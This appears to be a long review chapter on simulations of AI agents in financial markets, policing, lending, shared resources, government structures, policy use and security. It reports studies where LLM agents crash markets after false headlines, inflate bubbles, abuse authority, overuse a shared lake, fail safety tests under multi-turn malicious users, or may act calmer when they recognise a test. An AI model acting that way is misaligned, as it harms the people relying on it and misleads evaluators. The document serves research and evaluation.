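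Haoyang Liu, who discussed the paper at a Federal Reserve conference, points out in *AI and Financial Stability* that almost all the information available to an AI system is public, so it is hard to say what its private tip would be in a real market. The professionals' results are also from before 2009, and their successors may behave differently. Liu suggests another explanation of the result, that the people who trained the models may have taught them not to herd.

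Liu's point about public information matters most for assessing AI risk. Agents that never look at each other's trades can still all sell at once if they interpret the same news the same way.

### Shared information

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested this directly. They split each agent's trade into a part that responds to the gap between the price and the true value, and a remainder. If the remainders are independent, they cancel out in a large market. If their average correlation is ρ and each has variance σ², the variance of the average over N agents is

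(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

and the second term stays however many agents there are. It plays the same role as a shared fault in the fleet model of Nagaraj and Lee.

To measure the correlation, the researchers gave seven language models 64 market situations. They found σ² = 0.021 and a floor of 0.010, so ρ was just under half. Averaging ten such agents leaves a variance of about 0.011, five times the value for independent agents. More capable models had more strongly correlated remainders, while models from the same company were no more alike than models from different ones. The latter result counts against trying to reduce the risk by buying from several suppliers. But the 21 pairs in this analysis come from only seven models, and the two measures of capability give sharply different results for some of them, so the link with capability needs a larger test.

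The market simulation lasts 100 rounds. A share is worth $100 at first, $120 from round 33 and $90 from round 66. In each round, every agent sees recent prices, its own cash and shares, and a noisy estimate of the true value, then decides how many shares to buy or sell. The rest of the market consists of "noise traders", who trade at random. The price follows

new price = old price + δ × (shares bought − shares sold)/N

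where N is the number of traders and δ is larger when the market is less liquid. The researchers varied the share of language models from none to all, with Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

As language models replaced noise traders, the price stayed closer to the true value. With no noise traders left, the average error was about $1.33 for Gemini, $1.69 for Haiku and $2.10 for Sonnet. The more cautiously a model traded on a given gap, the larger the error it left. This improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because the agents received an estimate of the true value and replaced traders who ignored it. The experiment doesn't show whether language models would do better than professional investors.

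In a second experiment, every agent also read eight comments per round claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high and telling traders to use a lower figure. When the true value rose to $120, an agent that believed the comments would value the share at $92–96 and sell it at $100. Adding language models now increased the average error, reversing the earlier effect. With no noise traders left, the error was five to seven times that of a market made up only of noise traders. Sonnet's orders moved the price towards the true value only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were harmless.

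The misleading comments were persistent and unanimous and included instructions on how to trade, so this is close to a worst case. Each condition had only three runs, but the same models in the same market made prices more accurate or much less accurate depending on what they read. No test of a single agent's trading record would reveal this effect.

### Bubbles

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, gave agents no shared news at all. Six agents each forecast the price of a share for 50 periods, and

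price = (average forecast + 3)/1.05

where 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is (60 + 3)/1.05 = 60, which is the share's true value. But if everyone keeps forecasting 100, the price is 98.1, so they are nearly right. The agents earn points for accuracy, and each would get about 1,200 of a possible 1,300. A single agent that forecast 60 in this market would earn nothing.

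Optimistic forecasts can therefore be self-fulfilling, but only to a limited extent. When forecasts are above 60, the price is always slightly below them, so it keeps rising only if agents keep forecasting increases. If the price's gap above 60 grows by 5% a period, the forecasts are exactly right, but at that rate a gap of 40 would take about 65 periods to reach 940. Most of the bubbles grew much faster because agents extrapolated the upward trend.

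In the original experiment with human participants, five of six markets produced bubbles, which the paper defines as a price above 300 for at least three periods in a row. The researchers repeated the experiment with 15 language models, using six copies of one model at a time. Four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, always produced bubbles. Another did so in 40% of runs, and the remaining ten never did. With GPT-5 Mini and two Gemini models, prices stayed at or very near 60. Bubbles seem to form when a model is skilled enough to extend a trend but not skilled enough to work out the true value. Qwen3-14B stopped producing bubbles when the researchers switched off its reasoning.

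They then put six different models in one market. Only two of the six had produced bubbles in single-model markets, but about half of the 50 mixed runs had one. Some bubbles began after 25 calm periods. Every run used the same models, instructions and rules, so the runs differed only because of randomness in the models' answers. Testing each model separately would not have shown whether the mixed market would be stable.

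Part of the reason is that agents adapt. In a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B, Gemini-3-Flash at first forecast 60, then switched to predicting what the others would forecast. It earned 536 points a period on average, against 388 for the Qwen agents. GPT-5 Mini also gave up on 60 in the same position, but it adapted more cautiously and earned only 320 points. Both changes made sense for the agent, but Gemini-3-Flash's made the bubbles shorter and sharper, while GPT-5 Mini's made them slower.

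This was only one mixture of models. Markets with five Qwen agents and one agent running a different model always produced bubbles, so mixing models doesn't necessarily make the outcome unpredictable.

### From a headline to a crash

Wang and Saxena first measured how language models trade and then simulated the consequences. They gave GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash 108 descriptions of a market, three times each. In every description, the agent held 300 shares and could buy, sell or hold. Half of the descriptions included an unsourced headline saying that regulators were investigating the company's accounts. DeepSeek and Gemini always sold after this headline, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of their shares.

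Without a headline, the models differed more. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had fallen 6% and its shares were already worth less than it had paid. After a fall, Gemini sometimes bought and sometimes sold.

The researchers then simulated an hour of trading in one-second steps. They used the market in which buyers take 80 shares a second for each dollar the price is below $100. Each agent makes a decision every four minutes, at a different moment from the others, and buys or sells with the measured probabilities. Each share sold lowers the price by $0.0004, or by up to five times as much when the market is volatile. The fake headline reaches about 93% of agents.

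Without agents, the headline lowered the price by only 0.1%. With DeepSeek agents, it caused a fall of at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150 and 92% with 200. With 300 or more agents, the price crashed in every run for all three models.

A hand calculation partly reproduces this result. If 93% of N agents sell 300 shares each over 240 seconds, they sell about 1.17 × N shares a second, and the price falls by that number divided by 80. A fall of $5 therefore takes about 343 agents. In the simulation, fewer than 200 were enough, mainly because falling prices reduced liquidity, so each later sale lowered the price more. When the researchers switched this effect off, 200 agents never caused a crash and 400 always did, as the calculation predicts. The danger could be seen without the simulation, but simulating it roughly halved the estimate of how many agents would be dangerous.

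Some agents also deepened the crash without any false news. The selling program alone made the price fall 9.2%. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price fell 17.3% because the agents sold as their losses grew. It fell 35.9% when they made decisions every minute instead of every four minutes. With Luna agents, which ignored price changes, it still fell 9.2%.

The most useful results concern safeguards. One standard precaution is a stop-loss order, which automatically sells a holding once it has lost a set amount. When agents used these orders with a threshold of 3%, the share lost over half its value in 400 of the 450 shocks, because the first sales lowered the price enough to trigger other agents' orders, and so on. A rule that made an agent stop trading at the same threshold, without selling, prevented the agents from deepening the outside crash. Combining it with a second rule, which froze new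 orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall, removed the crashes that the agents caused. A list of missing controls probably couldn't distinguish the helpful loss limit from the harmful one, because both protect a single investor.

The simulation included a version of the American exchanges' trading pause, which is triggered when a price moves more than 5% from its average over the last five minutes. The pause did not start in any of 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' sales arrived over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price.

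These results depend on every agent managing a small account of the same size and trading the same share. The basic market is also thin, and in a market five times as deep, about 1,500 agents were needed to cause the crash. That is around 1% of the automated trading accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026. Real accounts hold many different shares, so 1% of them would be a large proportion to react to one headline about one company.

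### Why the results differ

The four trading studies seem to reach conflicting conclusions about whether AI traders calm or disturb markets, but their agents traded in quite different situations.

| Study | What agents know | What sets the price | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Lee | A private tip and earlier trades | Trades, one at a time | Less herding than professionals |
| Ross and colleagues | An estimate of the true value, and sometimes shared comments | Purchases minus sales, divided by the number of traders | More accurate prices, unless the comments mislead |
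| Saxena and colleagues | Past prices, the dividend and the interest rate | The average forecast | Depends on the model, and unpredictable in one mixed market |
| Wang and Saxena | Recent prices, the agent's own position and sometimes a headline | Shares sold, in a market of fixed depth | Crashes above a certain number of agents |

Assumptions about liquidity explain part of the difference. Ross and colleagues divide orders by the number of traders, so doubling the number of agents does not double their effect on the price. Wang and Saxena keep market depth fixed as they add agents, which almost guarantees that large numbers will be dangerous. Neither assumption is obviously right, because new AI traders might bring new money that deepens a market, or they might crowd into shares that few other people trade.

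Some of the crash results also depend on liquidity. With twice as many informed buyers, 400 DeepSeek agents no longer turned a moderate selling program into a crash, but the headline still caused a crash every time.

Using several models helped in some cases. When Wang and Saxena mixed their three models, 400 agents deepened the outside crash to 12.8% instead of 17.3%, because a third of them behaved like Luna. Mixing did not reduce the headline crash, since all three models sold on the headline. A mix of models protects a market only against things that the models react to differently. In the study of bubbles, it made the market harder to predict.

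Prompts affected every kind of result. They changed sellers' prices, induced some herding and altered how agents responded to news. Wang and Saxena gave agents five investor personalities, such as a cautious retiree and a day trader. With these personalities, 200 DeepSeek agents crashed the market in 4% of headline runs, down from about 92%, but 400 agents still crashed it every time. The personalities also made Luna more dangerous in one way, because some of its agents now sold when prices fell.

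Changing the model version can reverse a result. OpenAI's o3 produced a bubble in every run, while GPT-5 Mini produced none. Earlier research had suggested that language models traded too rationally to create bubbles. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that they usually kept prices near the true value, even when different models traded together. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found instead that they reproduced well-known human biases, such as expecting recent trends to continue, and that prompts could change these biases.

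Two results held under most of the changes researchers tried. Language models that set prices keep them above the competitive level with different prompts, a newer model, unequal firms and rivals that use other algorithms. In 14 of the 15 versions of a thin market that Wang and Saxena tested, 400 agents reacting to one false headline caused a crash in every run. In the remaining version, agents made decisions at intervals of one to ten minutes instead of every four, which spread out their sales. Only 13% of those runs crashed with 400 agents, but 97% did with 600. Each finding comes from a single research team and one basic market, and neither shows how likely such an event is in a real market.

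### Whether the agents behave like real traders

A simulation can study language models themselves, to learn how AI traders would behave, or use them as substitutes for people. The second use requires much more evidence that the models act like people.

*Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI traders with assigned traits behave as financial theory predicts. The researchers used prompts to give 32 agents different traits, such as a dislike of losses or a tendency to follow the majority. The agents traded five American shares at 2024 prices and decided every ten trading days whether to change strategy. The study covered four traits in four language models, and the trait affected this decision as predicted in six of the 16 cases. Dislike of losses had the predicted effect in all four models, following the majority in only one, and sensitivity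 to mispriced shares in none. This is a fairly weak performance, since the prompt had told the agents what sort of investor to be.

Models may also remember the event or experiment that researchers are trying to simulate. Wang and Saxena showed their models a false report from 2013, when hackers took over a news agency's Twitter account and announced that explosions had injured Barack Obama. Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other answers called the report a hoax or mentioned the 2013 hack. When the researchers replaced Obama's name with "the President", Gemini sold in 96% of cases. A test using only famous hoaxes would have made the model look much more careful than it is with new ones.

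Saxena and colleagues found that several of their most advanced models could identify the 2008 experiment on which their market was based from its instructions, but none knew how high prices had risen in that experiment's bubbles. The researchers argue that memory did not drive the main results, partly because the models did not reproduce the results from human participants. But a model that recognises a test of bubbles might be less likely to start one, in which case its calm behaviour in the test would be weak evidence of how it would behave in a real market.

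Using the measured behaviour of AI agents avoids some of these problems. Wang and Saxena drew decisions from measured probabilities, and checked this shortcut by having Luna make about 10,000 live decisions in the simulated market after the headline. With 200 agents, nine of ten runs crashed with either method. This confirms that the shortcut was accurate for that model and shock, but it doesn't show that the simulated buyers, liquidity and reaction times match those of a real exchange.

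### Project Logos and the Bank of England

In June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, announced Project Logos with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project will put AI agents in charge of investment portfolios in a simulated market and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. The partners want to know how the agents interpret information, move money and respond to limits, and what makes their decisions more or less alike.

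According to an outline of the project, the Logos team will also study how agents amplify shocks when markets are under stress, and test interventions that might change this. The team plans to produce a working prototype and a report. In June 2026, the BIS project page listed Logos as ongoing and gave no results.

According to Wang and Saxena, the Bank of England warned publicly in mid-2026 that autonomous AI agents could trigger a market meltdown. Logos had barely started by then, so its findings probably had little influence on the warning. The comparison with rule-based managers should be more informative than one with traders who act at random. Central banks also have the resources to test many more versions of a market than a small research team can. However, none of the five tasks in the outline involves checking the simulated trades against records of real ones.

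## Simulated institutions and populations

Police forces, banks and welfare offices react to the results of their own past decisions, much as traders react to a price. But the effects can take years to appear, and the only evidence may be in the institution's own records. Two older studies, one of policing and one of lending, show how a fixed dataset and a simulation can lead to different conclusions about such institutions.

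### Predictive policing

By the mid-2010s, many American police forces were using software to predict where crime would occur so they could send patrols there. One large vendor, PredPol, had published its algorithm, which resembles the aftershock model described earlier. Each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted crime rate in the same area. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, applied this algorithm to drug crime in Oakland, California.

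Lum and Isaac began by comparing two fixed datasets. According to police records for 2010, two areas where most residents were poor and non-white had about 200 times more drug arrests than the areas outside them. To estimate actual drug use, they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population, an artificial list of residents that resembles Oakland's real population. This suggested that drug use was fairly even across the city. They then ran the algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar.

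That result comes from biased records and involves no feedback. To add feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would record 20% more crime wherever the software sent them, and fed the extra records into the next day's forecast. The gap between the predicted crime rate in the targeted areas and the rate elsewhere then kept growing. The simulation shows what would happen if officers behaved this way, but it isn't evidence that they do.

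Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain the effect with an urn. One officer covers two districts, and the urn holds a ball for every recorded crime, coloured by district. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back, and patrols the district of that colour. The officer then adds another ball of that colour for every crime found there, but adds none for crimes in the other district that day.

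In their Oakland data, the district with the most records starts with 609 balls and the second with 379. The estimated crime rates are 3.69 incidents a day in the first and 2.82 in the second, so the first should get 56.7% of patrols. It starts with 61.6% (609/988). Over 100 days, the officer can expect to record about 227 crimes in the first district (61.6 × 3.69) and 108 in the second (38.4 × 2.82). If we add these to the urn and repeat, the first three rounds go as follows.

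| Days | First district's share of patrols | Its share of new records | Its true share of crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 61.6% | 67.8% | 56.7% |
| 101–200 | 63.2% | 69.2% | 56.7% |
| 201–300 | 64.4% | 70.3% | 56.7% |

An analyst who checked the software against new records would conclude that it sent too few patrols to the first district, when it already sent too many. More records of the same kind would only reinforce this wrong conclusion.

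In the long run, the urn model sends every patrol to the district with the higher crime rate, even if the rates are as close as 10% and 11%. If the rates are equal and each district starts with one ball, a district's final share of patrols is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%.

Ensign and colleagues proved these results with known theorems about urns, and needed simulation only when they let old records expire, as PredPol's algorithm does. They also found a remedy. If patrols go to one district 90% of the time, the software should discard 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. Equal crime rates then produce equal numbers of records, because 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. When the researchers filtered the algorithm's input this way, its predictions fluctuated around the correct shares.

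Calls from residents also weaken the loop, since people can report a crime whether or not a patrol is nearby. If calls and patrols count equally, the formula gives the first Oakland district about 60% of patrols in the long run, fairly close to the correct 57%. This assumes residents everywhere report crime at the true rate, but Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that they don't.

Neither study observed a real deployment. The Markup (2021) points out that the Oakland study used no actual PredPol predictions, and that outsiders have rarely reviewed such software because the companies haven't released their raw data. HRDAG, a human rights research group, explains in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland records include crimes that led to no arrest and closely resemble the data PredPol uses. The AI Incident Database includes Lum and Isaac's article among its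 reports on PredPol, so part of the database's evidence comes from a simulation.

### Lending over many rounds

A bank that uses software to decide who gets a loan might try to be fair by following a rule called equality of opportunity, which requires that the same share of each group get a loan among people who would repay. An analyst can check whether the bank meets the rule on any one dataset. But the loans also change people's credit scores, and so change who qualifies next time.

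*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) works out the effect of a single round of lending. Suppose a repaid loan adds 10 points to the borrower's score and a default subtracts 20. A borrower with a 60% chance of repaying then loses two points on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20). If the bank has to lower its threshold for a disadvantaged group to satisfy the fairness rule, it may make many loans like this, which would lower the group's average score.

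*ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes a Google simulation that repeats the process over many rounds. The gap in credit scores between the groups was wider when the bank followed the rule than when it simply maximised profit, but the disadvantaged group also received significantly more loans. Whether that group was better off depends on whether credit scores or loans matter more.

The simulation also showed that a bank can satisfy the rule in every round and still break it overall. Suppose that in the first year the bank lends to half of the applicants in each group who would repay, and in the second year to 90% of such applicants. If one group has 100 of these applicants in the first year and 300 in the second, 80% of them get loans over the two years. If the other group has 300 and then 100, 60% do.

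According to Srinivasan, a fixed dataset can also mislead because a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A simulation avoids this gap only because its designers choose everyone's chance of repaying. Srinivasan calls this one, which has a single feedback loop, highly simplified. Over longer periods, economic conditions might matter more than lending rules, according to the 2018 paper. *FairSense* (2025), a method for simulating such systems, adds that the strength of the loop depends on details such as how many points a borrower loses for defaulting, and that designers may find it hard to foresee the combined effect of these details.

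### Users, agents and tools

More recent simulations use language models in place of formulas. *HAICOSYSTEM* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested how safely AI agents behave when they must deal with a user and use tools at the same time. Some users are malicious, and others are just vague about what they want. The agent doesn't see the user's goal, and the user doesn't see the agent's tools. In one of the 132 scenarios, smoke appears in the kitchen of a smart home, and the user tries to persuade the agent that there is no fire.

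The researchers tested 12 models as the agent, running 660 episodes with each. GPT-4o played the users, produced the tools' responses and judged whether the agent had done anything risky. It judged 62% of episodes to be risky, with rates from 49% to 71% across the models. The researchers also tested two reasoning models, which had lower rates of 47% (OpenAI's o1) and 35% (DeepSeek's R1). All of these models are now fairly old.

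The researchers designed the scenarios to be dangerous and counted an episode as risky if the agent failed on any of five kinds of risk, so the 62% does not estimate how often agents cause harm in ordinary use. The comparisons between conditions are more useful. In scenarios taken from one set of known attacks, GPT-4-turbo failed up to three times as often when the user could keep talking as when the user could send only one message. Benign users sometimes made agents safer by answering their questions. For most models, malicious users were more dangerous when the agent had tools.

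Longer conversations could produce more failures simply because they offer more chances to fail. If each message had an independent 10% chance of getting a harmful response, the chance of at least one harmful response in six messages would be 47%. But extra turns increased failures with two older sets of attacks and not with a third, which was released after GPT-4-turbo. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model's developers had already trained it to resist the published wording of the older attacks. If so, a fixed list of those attacks made the model look safer than it was, because simulated users could reword them.

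To check the simulation, the researchers read 100 episodes. They rated the simulated user believable in 92% of them and found the tools' responses free of critical errors in 94%. In a separate check, experts found the automatic judge 90% accurate at identifying risks. The general pattern also held when Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced GPT-4o as both user and judge, so it doesn't seem to be specific to GPT-4o.

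### Sharing a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a resource. In one version, five copies of a language model share a lake that holds 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, see what everyone took, and talk. If fewer than five tons of fish then remain, the fishery collapses. Otherwise the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. Two other versions, about a pasture and a polluted river, use the same mathematics.

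If each of the five agents takes 10 tons of fish a month, 50 of the lake's 100 tons remain and grow back to 100, so the agents can continue indefinitely. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 tons by the start of the second month and 40 by the start of the third, when the agents empty the lake. Over a year, they would catch 600 tons in the first case and 160 in the second.

Only five of the fifteen models ever made the resource last the full twelve months. GPT-4o did best, succeeding in 53% of its runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 47%. Copies of Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Haiku used up everything in the first month of every run. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

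The researchers then changed one condition at a time. When they prevented agents from talking, overuse rose by about 22%. When they replaced one of GPT-4o's five agents with a selfish newcomer who joined after three months, the model's success rate fell from 53% to 33%. In some runs, however, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

Adding one sentence to the agents' memory extended survival by an average of four months. The sentence stated that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Piatti and colleagues present this as "universalization", the moral habit of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. But the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable limit, so it may have helped because they no longer had to calculate it. Their other tests are consistent with this, because models that were better at calculating the limit also sustained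 the resource for longer. Separating the two explanations would require asking the moral question without supplying the number.

### Changing the rules while keeping the model

Two copies of the same AI model can behave very differently under different rules. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, demonstrated this with a market of four buyers and four sellers. The buyers value a product at 100, 90, 70 and 50, while the sellers' costs are 30, 45, 65 and 85. The greatest possible gain from trade is

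(100 − 30) + (90 − 45) + (70 − 65) = 120

which requires three trades. The agents' values, costs and goals stayed the same, and only the rules of trade changed.

In a call market, everyone submits a sealed offer, and a fixed procedure matches the highest bids with the lowest asking prices. In a posted-offer market, sellers name prices and buyers choose among them. In a posted-bid market, buyers name prices and sellers choose. In a continuous double auction, agents arrive in random order and either accept an existing offer, post a new one or pass. In bilateral bargaining, each buyer is paired at random with a seller, and each side makes one proposal. The table gives the percentage of the possible gain that the agents achieved over 50 periods with each model.

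| Rule | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 88.6 |
| Continuous double auction | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 | 71.5 |
| Posted offers | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 |
| Posted bids | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 | 66.2 |
| Bilateral bargaining | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 | 56.4 |

Gemini traded perfectly in a call market but was the worst of the four models in a double auction, so testing it only in the call market would overstate its ability. The market rules also changed who gained. Buyers got 84% of the gain when sellers posted prices but only 14% when buyers posted them, because the side that posted made generous offers.

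Some of these differences come from the rules. With random pairs, even agents who always offered exactly their value or cost would achieve only about 84% of the possible gain on average, because random pairing often produces poor matches. The language-model agents achieved 56%. The pairing therefore explains about 16 of the 44 missing percentage points, a loss anyone could calculate without a language model, and the agents' offers explain the other 28. Chupilkin used only one set of values and costs, and warns against reading the percentages as stable facts about language models.

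Other work has found large effects in different settings. *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (2026) organised teams of agents according to seven historical political systems. With the same model, the gap between the best and worst system exceeded 57 percentage points, and no system was best for every model and task. Requiring agents to review each other's work sometimes improved the results and sometimes led to runaway loops of failure. S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, gave agents government posts under different structures of authority and scored 28,112 pieces of transcript for rule-breaking and abuse. Among models whose scores had not reached the limit of the scale, the structure of government affected corruption more than the choice of model did. They recommend such stress tests before anyone gives these agents real authority.

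These findings make it harder to assess a particular institution with a hazard catalogue. An entry such as "AI agents break rules" could apply to every government in the corruption study, but an official choosing between two structures would need to know which one makes rule-breaking more likely.

### Mapping interactions without running them

Researchers can also look for harmful interactions by working through written scenarios. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, a paper from the Fraunhofer institute FOKUS in Berlin, develops two in detail, one about an electricity grid with AI agents and the other about social welfare. It diagrams who interacts with whom and looks for patterns that no single agent would produce. It describes four such patterns in the electricity scenario, including herding by trading agents and collusion on prices, and "implicit social scoring" in the welfare scenario.

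A case of implicit social scoring might start when a housing office's agent marks a claimant as unreliable for missing an appointment. Agents at the job centre and the benefits office see the mark and demand more paperwork from her. With more forms to complete, she misses a deadline and gets another mark. As with STPA, a diagram is enough to show this loop, but not to estimate how much harm it would do.

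The scenario method takes few resources, and analysts can apply it to systems that are too large or secret to simulate. They can add the patterns they find to a hazard catalogue, and modellers can then test those patterns.

### Subjects and proxies

As with the simulated traders, how far to trust any simulation with LLM agents depends on whether the agents are themselves the subject of the study or proxies for people.

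The agents in the fishing simulation are subjects when we want to know how AI systems would share a resource. A result about GPT-4o is then a real observation of that model, though it might act differently with other instructions or in a richer setting. Piatti and colleagues also hope the simulation will help test theories of human psychology. For that purpose the agents are proxies, and the fishery's collapse in the first month is evidence about fishermen only if real people behave in much the same way.

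Zhou and colleagues use both kinds of agent in a single conversation, with the AI agent as the subject and the simulated user as a proxy for a real one. Rating a simulated user as believable is a fairly weak test, because a real criminal might be more inventive than GPT-4o, or might give up sooner. The researchers caution against replacing human testers with simulated ones. The failures they found are still useful evidence that the agent can fail, but the frequency of failure is less informative because it depends on how closely the simulated users resemble real ones.

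When researchers repeat a simulation with a newer model, the result may change. If they are studying the models themselves, this difference may be what they wanted to know, but if the agents stand in for the same people in both runs, at least one of the two models is a poor substitute. The experiments in which AI traders herded less than professionals give a reason to expect such differences, and the same problem affects wargames in which language models play governments.

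### Are simulated people realistic enough?

Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that researchers who use language models as proxies for people mostly check whether an agent sounds like the person it represents, when they should check whether it makes decisions in the same way. An agent playing a cautious saver can give sensible reasons for being careful and still respond to a change in interest rates in a way no real saver would. Training an agent on more personal stories may improve how it explains its decisions without improving the decisions.

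They also think many simulations focus too much on conversations between agents and too little on the agents' surroundings. The outcome on a social media platform depends heavily on what its software shows each person and what its moderators remove. If researchers leave these factors out, they may attribute a result to people's opinions when the ranking of posts caused it. Chupilkin's experiment supports this argument, because changing the rules of trade altered the outcome even though the agents stayed the same.

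The starting conditions can matter just as much. Suppose a government introduces a housing benefit, 30% of eligible people hear about it, and half of those apply, so take-up is 15%. If researchers describe the benefit in every agent's instructions, take-up in the simulation will be 50%, even if each agent responds exactly as a real person would. The mix of agents can also be wrong even when the share with each trait is right. If 20% of a town's residents are over 65 and 10% are students, drawing the two traits independently makes 2% of the agents students over 65, although few real students are that old.

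One reply is that the main obstacle is making individual agents realistic, and that realistic agents would produce realistic societies. Li and Tao attribute this view mainly to Anthis and colleagues. Its supporters can point to studies in which language models with assigned backgrounds reproduced survey answers and voting preferences. Li and Tao respond that even perfect agents would give wrong results in an unrealistic setting. The housing example shows why, but not that the setting is usually the larger source of error.

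Another objection is that writing explicit rules for the surroundings would bring back the rigidity of older agent-based models, with the rules determining the result and language models merely adding dialogue. Li and Tao accept that there is a tension here, but argue that leaving out the rules only hides the assumptions in the wording of prompts and the order in which agents act, where they are harder to examine.

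They ask researchers to test three things: whether agents respond sensibly when costs, incentives or limits change; whether changing one part of the setting, such as who sees a message, has a consistent effect on the overall result; and whether conclusions hold under changes that shouldn't matter, such as rewording a prompt. They also want researchers to report the full spread of results instead of a few striking runs. These tests would expose many fragile simulations, but a simulation could pass the second and third and still be wrong about people, so researchers still need to compare results with human behaviour.

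### Using simulations in policy

Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, discuss the risks of governments relying on such simulations. Even an accurate simulation can be dangerous, because a government could use a good model of how immigrants respond to policy either to improve their access to healthcare or to find the most effective way to deport them. Officials may also trust an inaccurate simulation because it looks technical and neutral.

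They consider validation especially difficult because nobody can observe what would have happened under policies a government rejected. This problem is less severe when a government can try a policy in some towns and not in others, but few governments would test a border closure or an emergency law this way.

They would let simulations inform policy only if the people whose behaviour is simulated help choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model, and can contest the results. They would also require a public record of who commissioned the work, who chose the scenarios and who checked them, and would not let the organisation paying for a simulation control its validation. Meeting these conditions would not prove that a model predicts well, but the people simulated may notice false assumptions that outside experts miss.

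Luo and colleagues expect governments to adopt these simulations slowly, which leaves time to agree on rules. They also worry that an early failure could damage trust in them for decades, as the Three Mile Island accident did with nuclear power. In the meantime, a rough result that enters an official record may become the baseline for later models.

They think historical data cannot fairly test simulations of marginalised groups, because past discrimination shaped the data. They want researchers to also check simulations against what members of these groups report about their own lives. In Oakland, the health survey gave a very different picture of drug use from the police records. If a police force tested a simulation of its patrols only against its own arrest records, the model that best reproduced where officers had already been would appear the most accurate.

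## Tests against adversaries that adapt

Computer security is a hard case for any method that relies on past records because attackers, unlike most people who apply for housing benefit, study a defence and look for a way around it. The field also has some of the best-kept hazard databases.

### What the security databases contain

MITRE ATT&CK, the technique library described earlier, groups more than 200 techniques by the attacker's aim, such as getting into a network, moving from one computer to another, or stealing data. A sister library, MITRE ATLAS, covers attacks on AI systems, such as corrupting the data a model learns from. It also includes case studies of real incidents and researchers' demonstrations.

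Defenders use these libraries mainly as checklists. A bank can go through the techniques that a particular criminal group has used, ask which ones its monitoring would detect, and fix the gaps. It can also hire testers to imitate the group. Shared names for techniques also help, because an analyst at one company can read another company's incident report without guessing what the terms mean. None of these uses requires knowing how often attackers use each technique.

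Vulnerability lists describe weaknesses in particular pieces of software. The main one, CVE, has over 300,000 entries, and many of them come with a severity score from 0 to 10 under a standard called CVSS. For most flaws that do some damage, version 3.1 of the standard gives

score = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)] + 8.22 × V × K × P × U

rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10. C, I and A stand for the harm to the secrecy, accuracy and availability of data, and each is 0.56 if the harm is high, 0.22 if it is low and 0 if there is none. The other four terms are larger when the attack is easier: when it works over the internet (V), needs no special conditions (K), needs no account (P) and needs no mistake by a user (U). A flaw that lets anyone on the internet take over a machine scores 5.9 + 3.9 = 9.8. If the attack works only under special conditions, K falls from 0.77 to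 0.44 and the score is 8.1.

The formula does not account for whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, so the score measures severity, not risk. It also scores each flaw separately. Suppose one flaw leaks a password to anyone who asks (5.3), and another lets any ordinary user take control of the machine (7.8). An attacker who uses both can do as much as with the 9.8 flaw. Analysts can score such a combination, but only if they notice it.

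### When attackers respond to the defence

Suppose a company's security team can guard against phishing or software flaws on a given day, but not both. The table shows how often an attack succeeds.

| | Team guards against phishing | Team guards against software flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker uses phishing | 10% | 30% |
| Attacker uses a software flaw | 20% | 5% |

Last year, 90% of attacks used phishing. The team therefore guards against phishing every day and expects 11% of attacks to succeed (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 20%). But attackers notice and switch to software flaws, so 20% succeed. If the team then follows the new records and guards against software flaws, the attackers switch back to phishing and 30% succeed.

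The team does better by being unpredictable. If it guards against phishing on a random 71% of days and against software flaws on the rest, both methods work 15.7% of the time, so attackers gain nothing by switching. To calculate this split, the team needs a list of the possible methods and their success rates, but not last year's frequencies. It doesn't need a simulation either, although it might if there were fifty methods and attackers took months to learn which one worked.

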